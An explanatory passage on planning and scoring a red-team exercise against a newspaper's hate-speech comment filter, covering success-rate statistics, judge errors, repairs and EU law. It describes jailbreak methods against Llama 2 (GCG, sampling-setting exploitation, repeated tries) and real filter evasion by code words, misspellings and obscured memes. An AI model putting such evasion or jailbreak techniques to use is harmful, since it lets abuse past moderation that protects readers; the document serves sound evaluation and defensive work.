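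The newspaper can't waive criminal law either. In Germany, for example, public incitement to hatred is a crime, so posting test comments on the live site could get testers into legal trouble. Even if they use only the private copy, a lawyer should check the rules on storing and sharing the comments.

### A scope for the newspaper's comment filter

The following scope assumes ten working days, comments in English and a filter that uses another company's model.

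| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the editor decide whether to release the filter |
| Target | A private copy of the whole comment section. Engineers don't change the model, threshold or reporting rules during the test. |
| Definition of hate speech | The newspaper's written policy. Attacks on political parties don't count, but testers note them separately. |
| Findings | A hateful comment that the site publishes, or a harmless comment that the filter rejects or false reports hide. Judges can mark a case as ambiguous. |
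| Access | In the first week, free accounts and the same rejection message that readers see. In the second week, the filter's scores and documentation as well. |
| Attempts | Ten goals for each tester, with up to 20 comments per goal |
| Testers | A moderator, an engineer who didn't build the filter and an outside specialist in online abuse try to publish hateful comments. Two readers write harmless ones, including some that quote or condemn abuse. All five also file false reports. |
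| Judges | Three paid members of each of the two groups that moderators most often see attacked. Two judge each comment in its thread, and the third resolves large disagreements. |
| Instructions | Half the goals are broad, and half name one type of weakness. All come with examples. Judges receive the full policy. |
| Rules of engagement | Testers post nothing on the live site, use no real readers' data and direct abuse only at an invented columnist. They describe destructive attacks without carrying them out, and stop if a test reaches a live system. |
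| Wellbeing | A clear warning before people sign up, at most an hour of hateful text a day in two sessions, full pay for anyone who stops, a debriefing and paid counselling |
| Legal protection | Written permission from the newspaper and the model's supplier, a lawyer's review, and a right to publish the findings after 90 days |
| Not covered | Images, other languages, attacks on other groups, and official demands for the log |

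The five testers can write at most 1,000 comments. If two of the six judges had to read each comment, each judge would read up to about 333. At one a minute, that would take about five and a half hours over the ten days, plus any time spent resolving disagreements. The daily limit of an hour is a guess and may be too high, since the participants in the Korean study became distressed within 45 minutes.

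## Scoring a red-team exercise

Three of the newspaper's five testers try to publish hateful comments. Each has ten goals and writes 20 comments per goal, for a total of 600. Suppose the site publishes 48 that the judges find hateful, and those 48 achieve 15 of the 30 goals. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so the newspaper has to decide what an attempt is. The rate is 8% if an attempt is a comment and 50% if it is a goal. If an attempt is one tester's whole ten days, and each tester got at least one hateful comment published, the rate is 100%.

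The same gap appears in a much larger exercise. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 AI models. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once. Participants averaged about 1,260 messages. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded. So either most participants sent far fewer, or skill matters much more than persistence.

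### Goals and thresholds

The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. A tester who only has to publish something rude will succeed more often than one who has to attack a protected group in words readers still understand.

The detector's threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the filter scores 100 reworded hateful comments, giving 30 of them less than 0.5 and another 25 between 0.5 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, 55 comments get through. Lowering it to 0.5 reduces that to 30, but the filter also rejects more harmless comments. An attack's success rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

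Some detectors are more sensitive to the choice of threshold than others. When Becker and colleagues varied the thresholds in their HateBench replication, TweetHate's F1 score hardly changed over a wide range, while the scores of HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain fell sharply outside a narrow range.

### The number of tries

If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an 8% chance per comment and 20 comments per goal, that is 81%. The newspaper's testers achieved only 50% of their goals, so the chances can't have been equal and independent. Some goals were probably easy and others close to impossible, which is useful to know before starting repairs.

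Differences in the number of tries can make a comparison between attacks meaningless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that compared two ways of getting Meta's Llama 2 model to answer harmful requests. One, GCG, adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words. The study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

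GCG sampled one response per request. Generation Exploitation sampled 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. If each response has only a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. The success rate per response stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose as the settings became more random.

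A simplified example shows how both can be true. If 20 out of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate per response is 20%, and after 49 tries each, still only 20% of the requests have worked. If all 100 requests work a fifth of the time, the rate per response is also 20%, but after 49 tries practically every request has worked at least once. More random settings moved Llama 2 towards the second case by giving requests that had almost never worked a small chance of working.

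Repetition alone can therefore succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best reached 88% with about as many tries, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't precise. Still, a new attack should have to beat plain repetition to count as an improvement. For the newspaper, this matters mainly if its filter is an LLM moderator, since a trained classifier would normally reject the same comment every time.

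### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. Comparing one response with the best of 392 fails this condition. It is like calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

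To compare methods fairly, a team could give each one the same number of tries. It could also reasonably give each the same amount of time or money, because one adjustment step in GCG may be much slower or more expensive for an attacker than generating one extra response.

Comparisons between types of harm often fail this condition too. If the newspaper's testers get 12% of antisemitic comments and 5% of homophobic ones past the filter, they may have made the antisemitic ones subtler. The comparison would be sounder if both sets were random samples of what readers post.

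The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate measures what it is supposed to measure. The 160 requests in the jailbreak comparison included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not seem harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported its highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, for this category. Many of those successes may have been models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

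These conditions don't apply to every exercise. Red teams often look for examples of failure without trying to measure how common it is, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that work from their criticism.

### Allowing for luck

Even a valid measurement depends on which texts the team happened to choose. Suppose the team submits 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%, because an attack with a 1% chance of success would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In general, *n* failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Even a 1% rate matters, because a harasser who submits 20 comments at that rate has an 18% chance of publishing at least one.

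When some attempts succeed, the usual 95% margin of error is:

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A success rate of 60% on 120 texts has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 69%. That margin is larger than the six-point difference between HateBench's two samples. Halving it requires four times as many texts.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent, which is rarely true in red teaming. Suppose the 120 texts are ten variants of each of 12 comments. If one variant gets through, the others probably have a better chance too. The effective number of texts is:

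*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of variants per comment, and ρ measures how strongly variants of the same comment share an outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If ρ is 0.5, the 120 texts provide about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the margin grows to 21 points. The instruction study by Feffer and colleagues had this weakness.

Reusing the same texts can also help a team tell whether a repair worked. Suppose 72 of 120 hateful texts get through before the repair and 60 afterwards, a drop from 60% to 50%. If these were two separate samples, the drop would be within the margin of error for the difference, which is more than 12 points. But if the team used the same texts both times, it can focus on the texts whose results changed. Perhaps the repaired filter caught 14 texts that it used to miss and missed two that it used to catch. If the repair had no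 effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

### Flaws that nobody found

A success rate doesn't show how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

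Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the filter and another finds 15, with six in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 50:

20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

The teams have found 29 different flaws between them, so about 21 would remain.

This works only if all the flaws are equally easy to find, and in a hate-speech filter they aren't. Both teams will notice that the filter misses common misspellings, but they may both be unaware of a coded expression that a small group uses. The six shared flaws could be the six that any team would find. The teams could then get the same counts even if the filter had several hundred obscure flaws, with the first team finding 14 of them and the second finding nine others.

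The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests misspellings and the other tests false reports, they will share few findings even if the system has few flaws. The teams must also agree on what counts as one flaw, since "mixed languages" could be a single flaw or a separate flaw for each pair of languages. Obvious flaws probably account for much of the overlap in most exercises, so the newspaper should treat 50 as a rough minimum.

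### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the examples have assumed that the judge is right. A judge's sensitivity is its recall, and its specificity is the share of harmless texts it correctly calls harmless. The rate it reports is, on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

GPT-5-mini, the judge in the HateBench replication, recognised 92% of the hateful texts in the original collection. It also called 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts hateful, which makes its specificity about 82%. Suppose a judge with the same error rates calls 40% of some comments hateful. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

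(0.40 + 0.82 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.82 − 1) ≈ 0.30

The judge's errors account for a quarter of the apparent problem. The error is much worse when hateful comments are rare. If only 2% of the comments are hateful, the judge will flag about 19% of them all, and nine out of ten flagged comments will be harmless.

This correction works only if the team knows the judge's error rates on the texts it is scoring. In Becker and colleagues' replication, GPT-5-mini disagreed with people on 6% of the texts by GPT-3.5 but 29% of those by OPT, an older model from Meta. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. In the example above, a specificity of 75% would put the true rate at 22%, while 90% would put it at 37%.

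A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on both systems succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels about 80% of the results from each correctly. Yet its average reported success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that it correctly labels 76% of successful attacks on the first system and mislabels 16% of failed attacks as successes. For the second system, those rates are 90% and 30%.

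Something similar may have happened in a real study they cite, which attacked two of Anthropic's models. With a simple rule as the judge, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it succeeded 64% of the time on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. The two judges give opposite rankings of the models, so at least one ranking is wrong, and a reader who saw only one set of results couldn't tell whether its ranking was correct.

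*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested model judges on attack results. People labelled 6,642 responses from four chatbots on a five-point scale, on which even a partial answer with caveats counted as harmful. On average, the four model judges did only slightly better than a coin flip when compared with these labels.

That conclusion is too broad. To save effort, people had labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already counted as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are the easiest to judge, so a judge would do much better on a complete set of results. The four judges were also fairly small, open models. But the study did find a real problem, because the responses it covered are the ones that raise a reported success rate.

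The judge's errors matter more as the number of tries grows. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes. An attack that never works but makes 100 tries per goal will seem to achieve 63% of its goals (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One of the attacks in the study made up to 10,000 tries per request. An attack that uses the judge's verdicts to improve may also get better at fooling the judge without making the chatbot any more harmful.

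The study recommends collecting several apparent successes per goal and multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In EvoHarmBench, where people confirmed about 84% of the apparent successes, this would lower the average from 80.3% to roughly 67%. The newspaper's exercise is small enough for people to judge every comment. A team that has to use a model as the judge should have people check a random sample of its verdicts for each type of attack, including attacks the model judged to have failed.

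### A detector that grades another system

Many red teams use a hate-speech or toxicity detector to score a model's replies. An early example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind. They had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to decide which replies were offensive.

The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. On test data, its labels matched human labels 84.5% of the time. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless replies could have produced the same total from a chatbot that was never offensive. This chatbot was sometimes offensive, since some of its published replies insult the user, but the count is a poor estimate of how often.

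The researchers then trained the question-writing model to get replies that the classifier would flag. The share of flagged replies rose above 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", for example by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. In one reply on this theme, the chatbot chose invisibility as a superpower because "it's always useful to be able to spy on other people". That is creepy, but many people wouldn't call it offensive. Some of the increase may therefore come from questions that exploited what the classifier counted as offensive.

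Perez and colleagues caught another mistake themselves. The classifier flagged questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as it flagged the chatbot's replies. A hostile human always spoke first in its training data, so it had learned to associate the opening message with offence. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, the share of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5.

One recommendation is to use a flawed classifier only to find possibly hateful replies for people to check. Reviewers can then discard the false positives, but they won't see the hateful replies that the classifier misses.

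The newspaper would have the same circularity problem if it used a detector to score the comments. In the extreme case, where the detector was its own filter, the measured success rate would be zero however much hate got through, because the site publishes only comments that the filter labels harmless. A second detector would find some of the hate, but if it had been trained on the same comments, it would probably miss much of what the filter missed. If both missed a coded insult, for example, the exercise would not count it, and the filter would look safer than one whose mistakes the second detector caught.

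### Perspective API as a shared yardstick

For almost a decade, much of the research on toxic language depended on one such judge, Perspective. In their study of its closure, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or examined it. Of these, 83 compared it with other detectors, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models, including in red teaming. The other 18 were critiques. Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and as more studies used it, researchers had to use it too if they wanted comparable results.

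Perspective's scores were less comparable over time than they seemed, because Google kept retraining the model. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text fragments used to test whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective had classed 21,744 of the prompts as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 by February 2023. The paper describes this as a 49% reduction, though the two counts give 46%. The text had not changed, but about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

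Comparing an old score with a new one could therefore make two equally toxic models look different. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, only 13 models' results changed, but 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place. The researchers could not find an announcement that explained the largest changes.

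Retraining may well have made Perspective more accurate, and a detector that never changes will become less accurate as language changes. But researchers could not keep using an old version or tell when a new one had replaced it. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever researchers add a new model to the comparison. If those scores change, the older results need rescoring too.

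The scores were also hard to interpret. A toxicity score of 0.7 didn't mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the comment was twice as bad as one scoring 0.35. Researchers often didn't report the thresholds they used to turn scores into verdicts. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation, so anyone who used it to grade long chatbot responses was grading only the beginning.

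Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop that made such errors hard to notice. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or with a benchmark it had labelled. On these tests, a model that had learned to treat the word "gay" as toxic could score better than one that hadn't.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. It says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that Jigsaw won't directly help users switch to another. After that date, nobody can use Perspective to rescore an old dataset or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have saved one version's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score new texts.

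The alternatives have some of the same problems. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI's Moderation service has fixed categories and a "latest" version that can change without the user knowing. Researchers can avoid the second problem by using a dated version, as Becker and colleagues did. Models that take a written policy let researchers choose their own definition, but researchers then have to record the policy as well as the model.

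The newspaper needs a much smaller test set. If it kept a few hundred comments that its judges have labelled, along with the policy they followed, it could check any future detector or model judge against the same standard.

### What a success rate can establish

One confirmed hateful comment on the test site is enough to prove a weakness, without any statistics. A team can also show that a repair helped against particular attacks if it keeps the judge, threshold and number of tries the same.

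Even an attack success rate of 0% cannot show that the filter is safe, because it may have a serious weakness that nobody on the team thought of. Perez and colleagues write that if no test produces harmful behaviour, this is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", but real attackers choose their own cases. Emoji, for example, fooled a classifier that had already been through four rounds of attack and repair.

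A success rate also counts every success equally, so the newspaper needs to record how severe each one is. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale AI, does this for chatbots that might help hackers. Graders first score the user's request before seeing the response, because a harmless response makes the request look innocent. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. The two scores together determine whether a finding is rated critical, high or medium. A working scanner for security holes is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Oathout and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request.

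The newspaper could similarly score both what a comment says and what happened after it was posted. A threat against a columnist that stayed up all night would rank above a mild insult that a moderator removed within a minute. Judges should score the wording before they learn how long the comment stayed up, for the same reason that Scale's graders read the request first. Wrongly rejected comments also need a severity score, since rejecting a joke matters less than rejecting a reader's account of being attacked.

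The effort an attack takes also matters. If each comment has an independent 8% chance of getting past the detector, a harasser needs 12.5 tries on average (1 ÷ 0.08). If a repair reduces the chance to 2%, he needs 50. His chance of succeeding within 20 tries falls from 81% to 33%, so the repair is useful, but about a third of harassers who try 20 times would still get through. The team should also record the hours, accounts and special knowledge that each success took. An attack that works half the time but requires a stolen password may be less urgent than one that works 5% of the time from a free account.

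Coverage is the range of groups, attack types and situations that the team tested. A high success rate can hide narrow coverage. The table shows the trade-off between the two in Perez and colleagues' experiment. Its last column gives the share of three-word sequences in the questions that were unique, a rough measure of variety. The human questions came from an earlier study in which paid testers tried to provoke chatbots.

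| Source of questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Model trained to provoke, kept close to the original | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Model trained to provoke, allowed to drift further | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 69.1% |

The attacker with the highest success rate mostly asked about invisibility, so it revealed the least about the chatbot's other weaknesses.

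Broad coverage also makes each result less certain. If the newspaper's testers spread their 600 comments over two groups, six types of attack and five article topics, they can write only ten comments for each of the 60 combinations. Even if all ten fail to get past the filter, the true success rate for that combination could still be about 26%. The team could start with a few comments in each combination and use the rest where something got through, but it would then have to report the two stages separately, because the second concentrates on the filter's weak points.

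## From findings to repair and release

The newspaper's test site published 48 hateful comments. Suppose 20 got through because of disguised spelling, 14 because the insult was coded or polite, and nine because the insult made sense only as a reply to an earlier comment. The other five were ordinary abuse, which the site published because the supplier's model had returned an error instead of a score. The testers also found that the filter rejects comments that quote abuse to condemn it.

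### From a report to a decision

Someone other than the original tester should reproduce each finding from a new account, using the same thread and model version. If the filter is an LLM moderator, this takes repeated attempts because its answers can vary.

The team then looks for the cause. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple method OpenAI used on its own moderation model. A program deleted pieces of a flagged text until its score fell below 0.8. This showed which words the score depended on and cut the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the model was mostly reacting to the right words. The rest exposed faults, such as a score that depended partly on full stops.

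The researchers also noticed that the model could label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. All 21 came from HateCheck, and training on these examples, which were written to expose false alarms, probably contributed to this one.

The number of comments behind a finding is a poor guide to its urgency. Only five of the 48 got through because of a missing score, but that fault should be repaired first because during an outage it would let everything through, including threats. Facebook ranked posts for human review by how severe the likely violation was and how far the post was likely to spread (Fortune, 2020). The newspaper could rank its findings in the same way.

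Each finding then needs a named owner, a deadline and a written decision to repair it, accept it or hold back the release. The question list by Feffer and colleagues includes the threshold of acceptable risk among the questions to answer before the exercise begins. That timing matters because an editor who has already announced a launch date will be tempted to decide that 48 is acceptable.

### Red teaming at OpenAI in 2022

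Markov and colleagues describe in unusual detail what happened to a red team's findings. OpenAI's staff attacked each new version of the moderation model as the last check before release. They found that a "#" raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets, and that the word "black" also raised it, even in a sentence about disliking black cats.

The engineers repaired these faults by changing the mix of training texts and adding synthetic examples. Many of these paired an insult with either a group of people or an object, so the model had to learn that neither the insult nor the group's name alone makes a text hateful. The table shows average precision (strictly, the area under the precision-recall curve) on real traffic to OpenAI's services.

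| Training data | Hateful content | Hateful threats | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.393 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic also added | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples made the model better at detecting hateful content but worse at recognising graphic violence. The real texts then raised the score for hateful content more than twice as much as the synthetic examples had. A newspaper with years of records of moderators' decisions should probably use those before it asks a red team to invent training examples.

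The model still tended to give higher hate scores to texts containing the word "gay", handled typos poorly and had been trained on little text in languages other than English. Markov and colleagues also thought that internal red teaming of every version would not scale.

OpenAI has since replaced the model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a successor built on GPT-4o that also accepts images, and OpenAI shut down the older text-only models in October 2025. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes much the same cycle of real traffic, expert labels and synthetic examples, but doesn't mention red teaming.

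On OpenAI's public test data, the successor scored 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hateful threats, compared with 0.797 and 0.727 for the 2022 model. Its scores were higher for harassment (0.832, up from 0.619) and violence (0.875, up from 0.737), so it was much better in some categories but apparently no better on English hate speech. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has revised its category definitions since 2022.

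### Repairs that leave the model alone

Retraining on attacks can help, but it is slow and can increase false alarms. Several other repairs change what happens before or after the model scores a comment.

**Normalising the text.** A program can turn look-alike symbols back into letters and remove stray spaces before the filter scores a comment. Work by Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, suggests how much disguised text a program could restore. They disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, changing one to five important words in each, and asked language models to recover the original words. GPT-4o-mini recovered most of the misspelled words, however many the researchers had changed. When they replaced a single word with an unfamiliar code word, it recovered the original only 40% of the time.

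Normalising should therefore help with many of the newspaper's 20 disguised comments but few of the 14 coded or polite ones. It can also damage innocent text, for example by mangling a name in another alphabet. A list of known code words would help for a while, but *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) warns that fixed glossaries quickly go out of date.

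**Combining detectors.** If the site rejects every comment that either of two detectors flags, it will miss less hate speech but reject more harmless comments. A better arrangement is for a fast, oversensitive classifier to select comments for a slower, more accurate model to check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company does this for biology and self-harm.

In the earlier example of a million comments, the lowest threshold caught 9,500 of the 10,000 hateful comments but also flagged 49,500 harmless ones. Suppose a second, slower model reviews all 59,000 and labels 95% of the hateful ones and 10% of the harmless ones as hateful. The site then catches 9,025 hateful comments and rejects 4,950 harmless ones. The original filter caught about as many hateful comments but rejected 19,800 harmless ones. The second model has to review only about 6% of the comments,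 but it can't catch a coded insult that the first classifier scores as harmless.

Careful review takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning.

**Limiting repeated tries.** At the earlier rate of 8% per comment, limiting a harasser to three tries instead of 20 cuts his chance of success from 81% to 22%. But a limit of three a day gives him 21 tries in a week, which raises his chance to 83%. The site could instead suspend posting after three rejections until a moderator reviews them. That would also stop a reader who keeps trying to quote the abuse he received, and it would do little against someone who has practised elsewhere.

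**Sending doubtful comments to people.** In its current developer guide, OpenAI says to treat moderation scores as signals for the application's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and suggests using them to fill human review queues. If 4% of the newspaper's 5,000 daily comments are doubtful, moderators have 200 to read, which takes more than three hours at one a minute. Comments that arrive after 10 p.m. either wait until morning or are published unchecked.

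Grouping near-identical posts can save moderators a lot of work. Kelley and colleagues mention a day in 2023 when a US child-protection centre received more than a million reports because of one viral meme, and coped only because software grouped them. Generative AI could take away this advantage by making every copy different.

The newspaper can change the written policy it gives an LLM moderator to allow quotations that condemn abuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, accept such a policy. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them. They are also slow and expensive, which makes them hard to run on every post. Harassers could also exploit the new exception, for instance by presenting their own insults as quotations.

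Some findings require no change to the filter. The site can hold a comment until a score arrives, and it can leave a reported comment visible until a moderator has read it.

### Release, limit or delay

A retest needs new comments that use the same tricks, but it would be unfair to compare them with the original 48. The team selected those because they got through, and some new variants would have failed even without a repair. The same new comments should therefore go through both the old and the repaired system. The results might look like this, with 50 comments for each weakness:

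| Weakness | Published by old system | Published by repaired system |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling | 31 | 6 |
| Coded or polite insults | 28 | 22 |
| Insults that depend on the thread | 26 | 11 |
| Missing score | 50 | 0 |

Suppose the repaired system also rejects 27 of 1,000 harmless comments from the archive, up from 20. On a site with 5,000 comments a day, it would reject about 35 more harmless comments daily.

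The newspaper could release the filter, delay it or release it with limits. Delay is less clearly the cautious choice here than it would be for many products, because the comment section would have to run without the filter in the meantime. A limited release makes more sense. The newspaper could close comments when the moderators go home and require a moderator to approve every comment under the columnist's articles, since coded insults still get past the filter.

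OpenAI often launches products with strict safety policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. A newspaper that copied this by rejecting more comments would mostly inconvenience innocent readers. It would do better to start by sending more comments to moderators.

The decision also needs a review date, because customers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them when OpenAI upgrades its moderation model. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) recommends trying new attacks on systems that a red team has already tested.

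### Whether real attackers do what red teams imagine

Fabian and Crisp, both at Google, write that their company's exercises helped it anticipate some of the attacks it later saw on AI systems. They don't list the attacks it failed to anticipate. Public cases are a better check, although they can't show what companies foresaw in private.

In September 2016, Google announced the technology that became Perspective. Users of 4chan's far-right politics board responded with "Operation Google", a plan to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found that the word "Google" appeared on the board at more than five times its usual rate on the day users announced the plan. Four days later the surge was over, though use of the word remained above normal. The slurs were as common as before.

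Few people took the plan elsewhere. At its peak, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in five of about three million sampled tweets. That count misses people who used the code without the hashtag, and Magu, Joshi and Luo found enough of them on Twitter to study in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017). Their study used the code to identify the people posting it, which is sensible when the individual words are harmless.

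Hosseini and colleagues' 2017 attack on Perspective used typos and punctuation, although 4chan's users had turned to code words the year before. In the COVID-19 experiment, code words were the most effective disguise. On average, fewer than three code words per statement were enough for GPT-4o-mini to miss half of the false statements, but it still caught over 80% of those with five misspelled words. Outsiders may not understand code words either, which limits how far the message can spread. Fillies and colleagues tested only whether language models understood them, so human readers might do better.

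WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI* reports a similar response in 2018, when conspiracy theorists began making memes with obscured or backwards text within about a week of learning how Facebook extracted words from images. Nobody knew whether this worked. Canton Ferrer and his colleagues published their tests of altered memes two years later, so real users may already know about an attack by the time researchers publish it.

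TikTok users who alter spellings switch to new codes, images or gestures when the platform starts detecting the old ones, says Daniel Klug, who studies the practice, in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. Many are members of marginalised groups who feel that the platform suppresses their posts. The newspaper's threat model leaves such people out. Its ordinary user has "no wish to evade anything", but he may well want to evade the filter after it rejects his comment for the third time. If the newspaper treated disguised spelling as evidence of hate, it would penalise him for working around the filter's mistake.

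A team that tests only text would also miss hate carried by sound. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (Geboers and Bösch, 2025) examines far-right posts on TikTok around German state elections in 2024. Users attached racist messages to popular songs, and others could copy a sound into their own videos by pressing one button. When TikTok removed a sound, people who had already heard it could upload it again under another name. TikTok's rules first mentioned audio trends as a form of coded hate in late 2024, by which time the practice was well established.

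In these cases, red teams could easily have predicted that people would disguise their messages, but it was harder to predict which disguise would catch on and who would use it. Speed also mattered, and a success rate doesn't measure it. Geboers and Bösch cite a test in which researchers reported 50 far-right TikTok accounts. TikTok eventually banned 23 of them, but by then their videos had at least two million views.

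The specialists Kelley and colleagues interviewed expect generative AI to make attacks faster, larger and easier for unskilled people. This forecast concerns the volume of attacks more than their form. A red team can test for this with little effort by submitting a thousand different versions of one insult and timing how long moderators take to clear them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to carry out and document the tests as well as disclose them, although Singh and colleagues describe only a duty to disclose. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

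This duty falls on the company that makes the model. If the newspaper's filter runs on such a model, that company must look for large-scale dangers, but it needn't check whether the model understands insults about columnists. The rule doesn't cover a small trained classifier. Comment moderation is also missing from the Act's list of high-risk uses, and lawmakers have postponed the obligations for uses on that list until December 2027.

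The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression. They must also do so before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A switch like Meta's from human reviewers to LLM moderators would probably count. The law lists testing algorithms among ways to reduce risk, but it doesn't specifically require a red team.

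These platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. The newspaper doesn't need an audit, because it is far too small and because the law's preamble treats a newspaper's comment section as a minor feature of a news site.

Outsiders still have trouble checking what platforms do. The law makes TikTok publish its reasons for removing posts, but Geboers and Bösch found that the published records don't identify the posts, so they couldn't tell whether TikTok had removed a hateful video or the user had deleted it.

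### Red teams without power over release

No law described here gives a red team the power to stop a release, and none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined stopped one. Feffer and colleagues also cite a survey of people at leading AI laboratories in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. This proposal is easy to support because commissioning a red team doesn't oblige a company to act on the findings.

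The usual reply is that findings are useful even if they don't delay the release. OpenAI's staff had no reported veto over release in 2022, but their findings led to specific changes in the training data. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies content moderation, told WIRED that attacks show designers how to strengthen a system, and that without them its weaknesses may go untested "until the moment it's most important that it works".

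This reply fails when nobody has to act on the findings, as with Facebook's image filter. A red team with a veto might have got the filter repaired. But a veto can also be misused, because testers spend their days looking at failures and may give too little weight to what happens without the product. Without a hate-speech filter, there could be more abuse.

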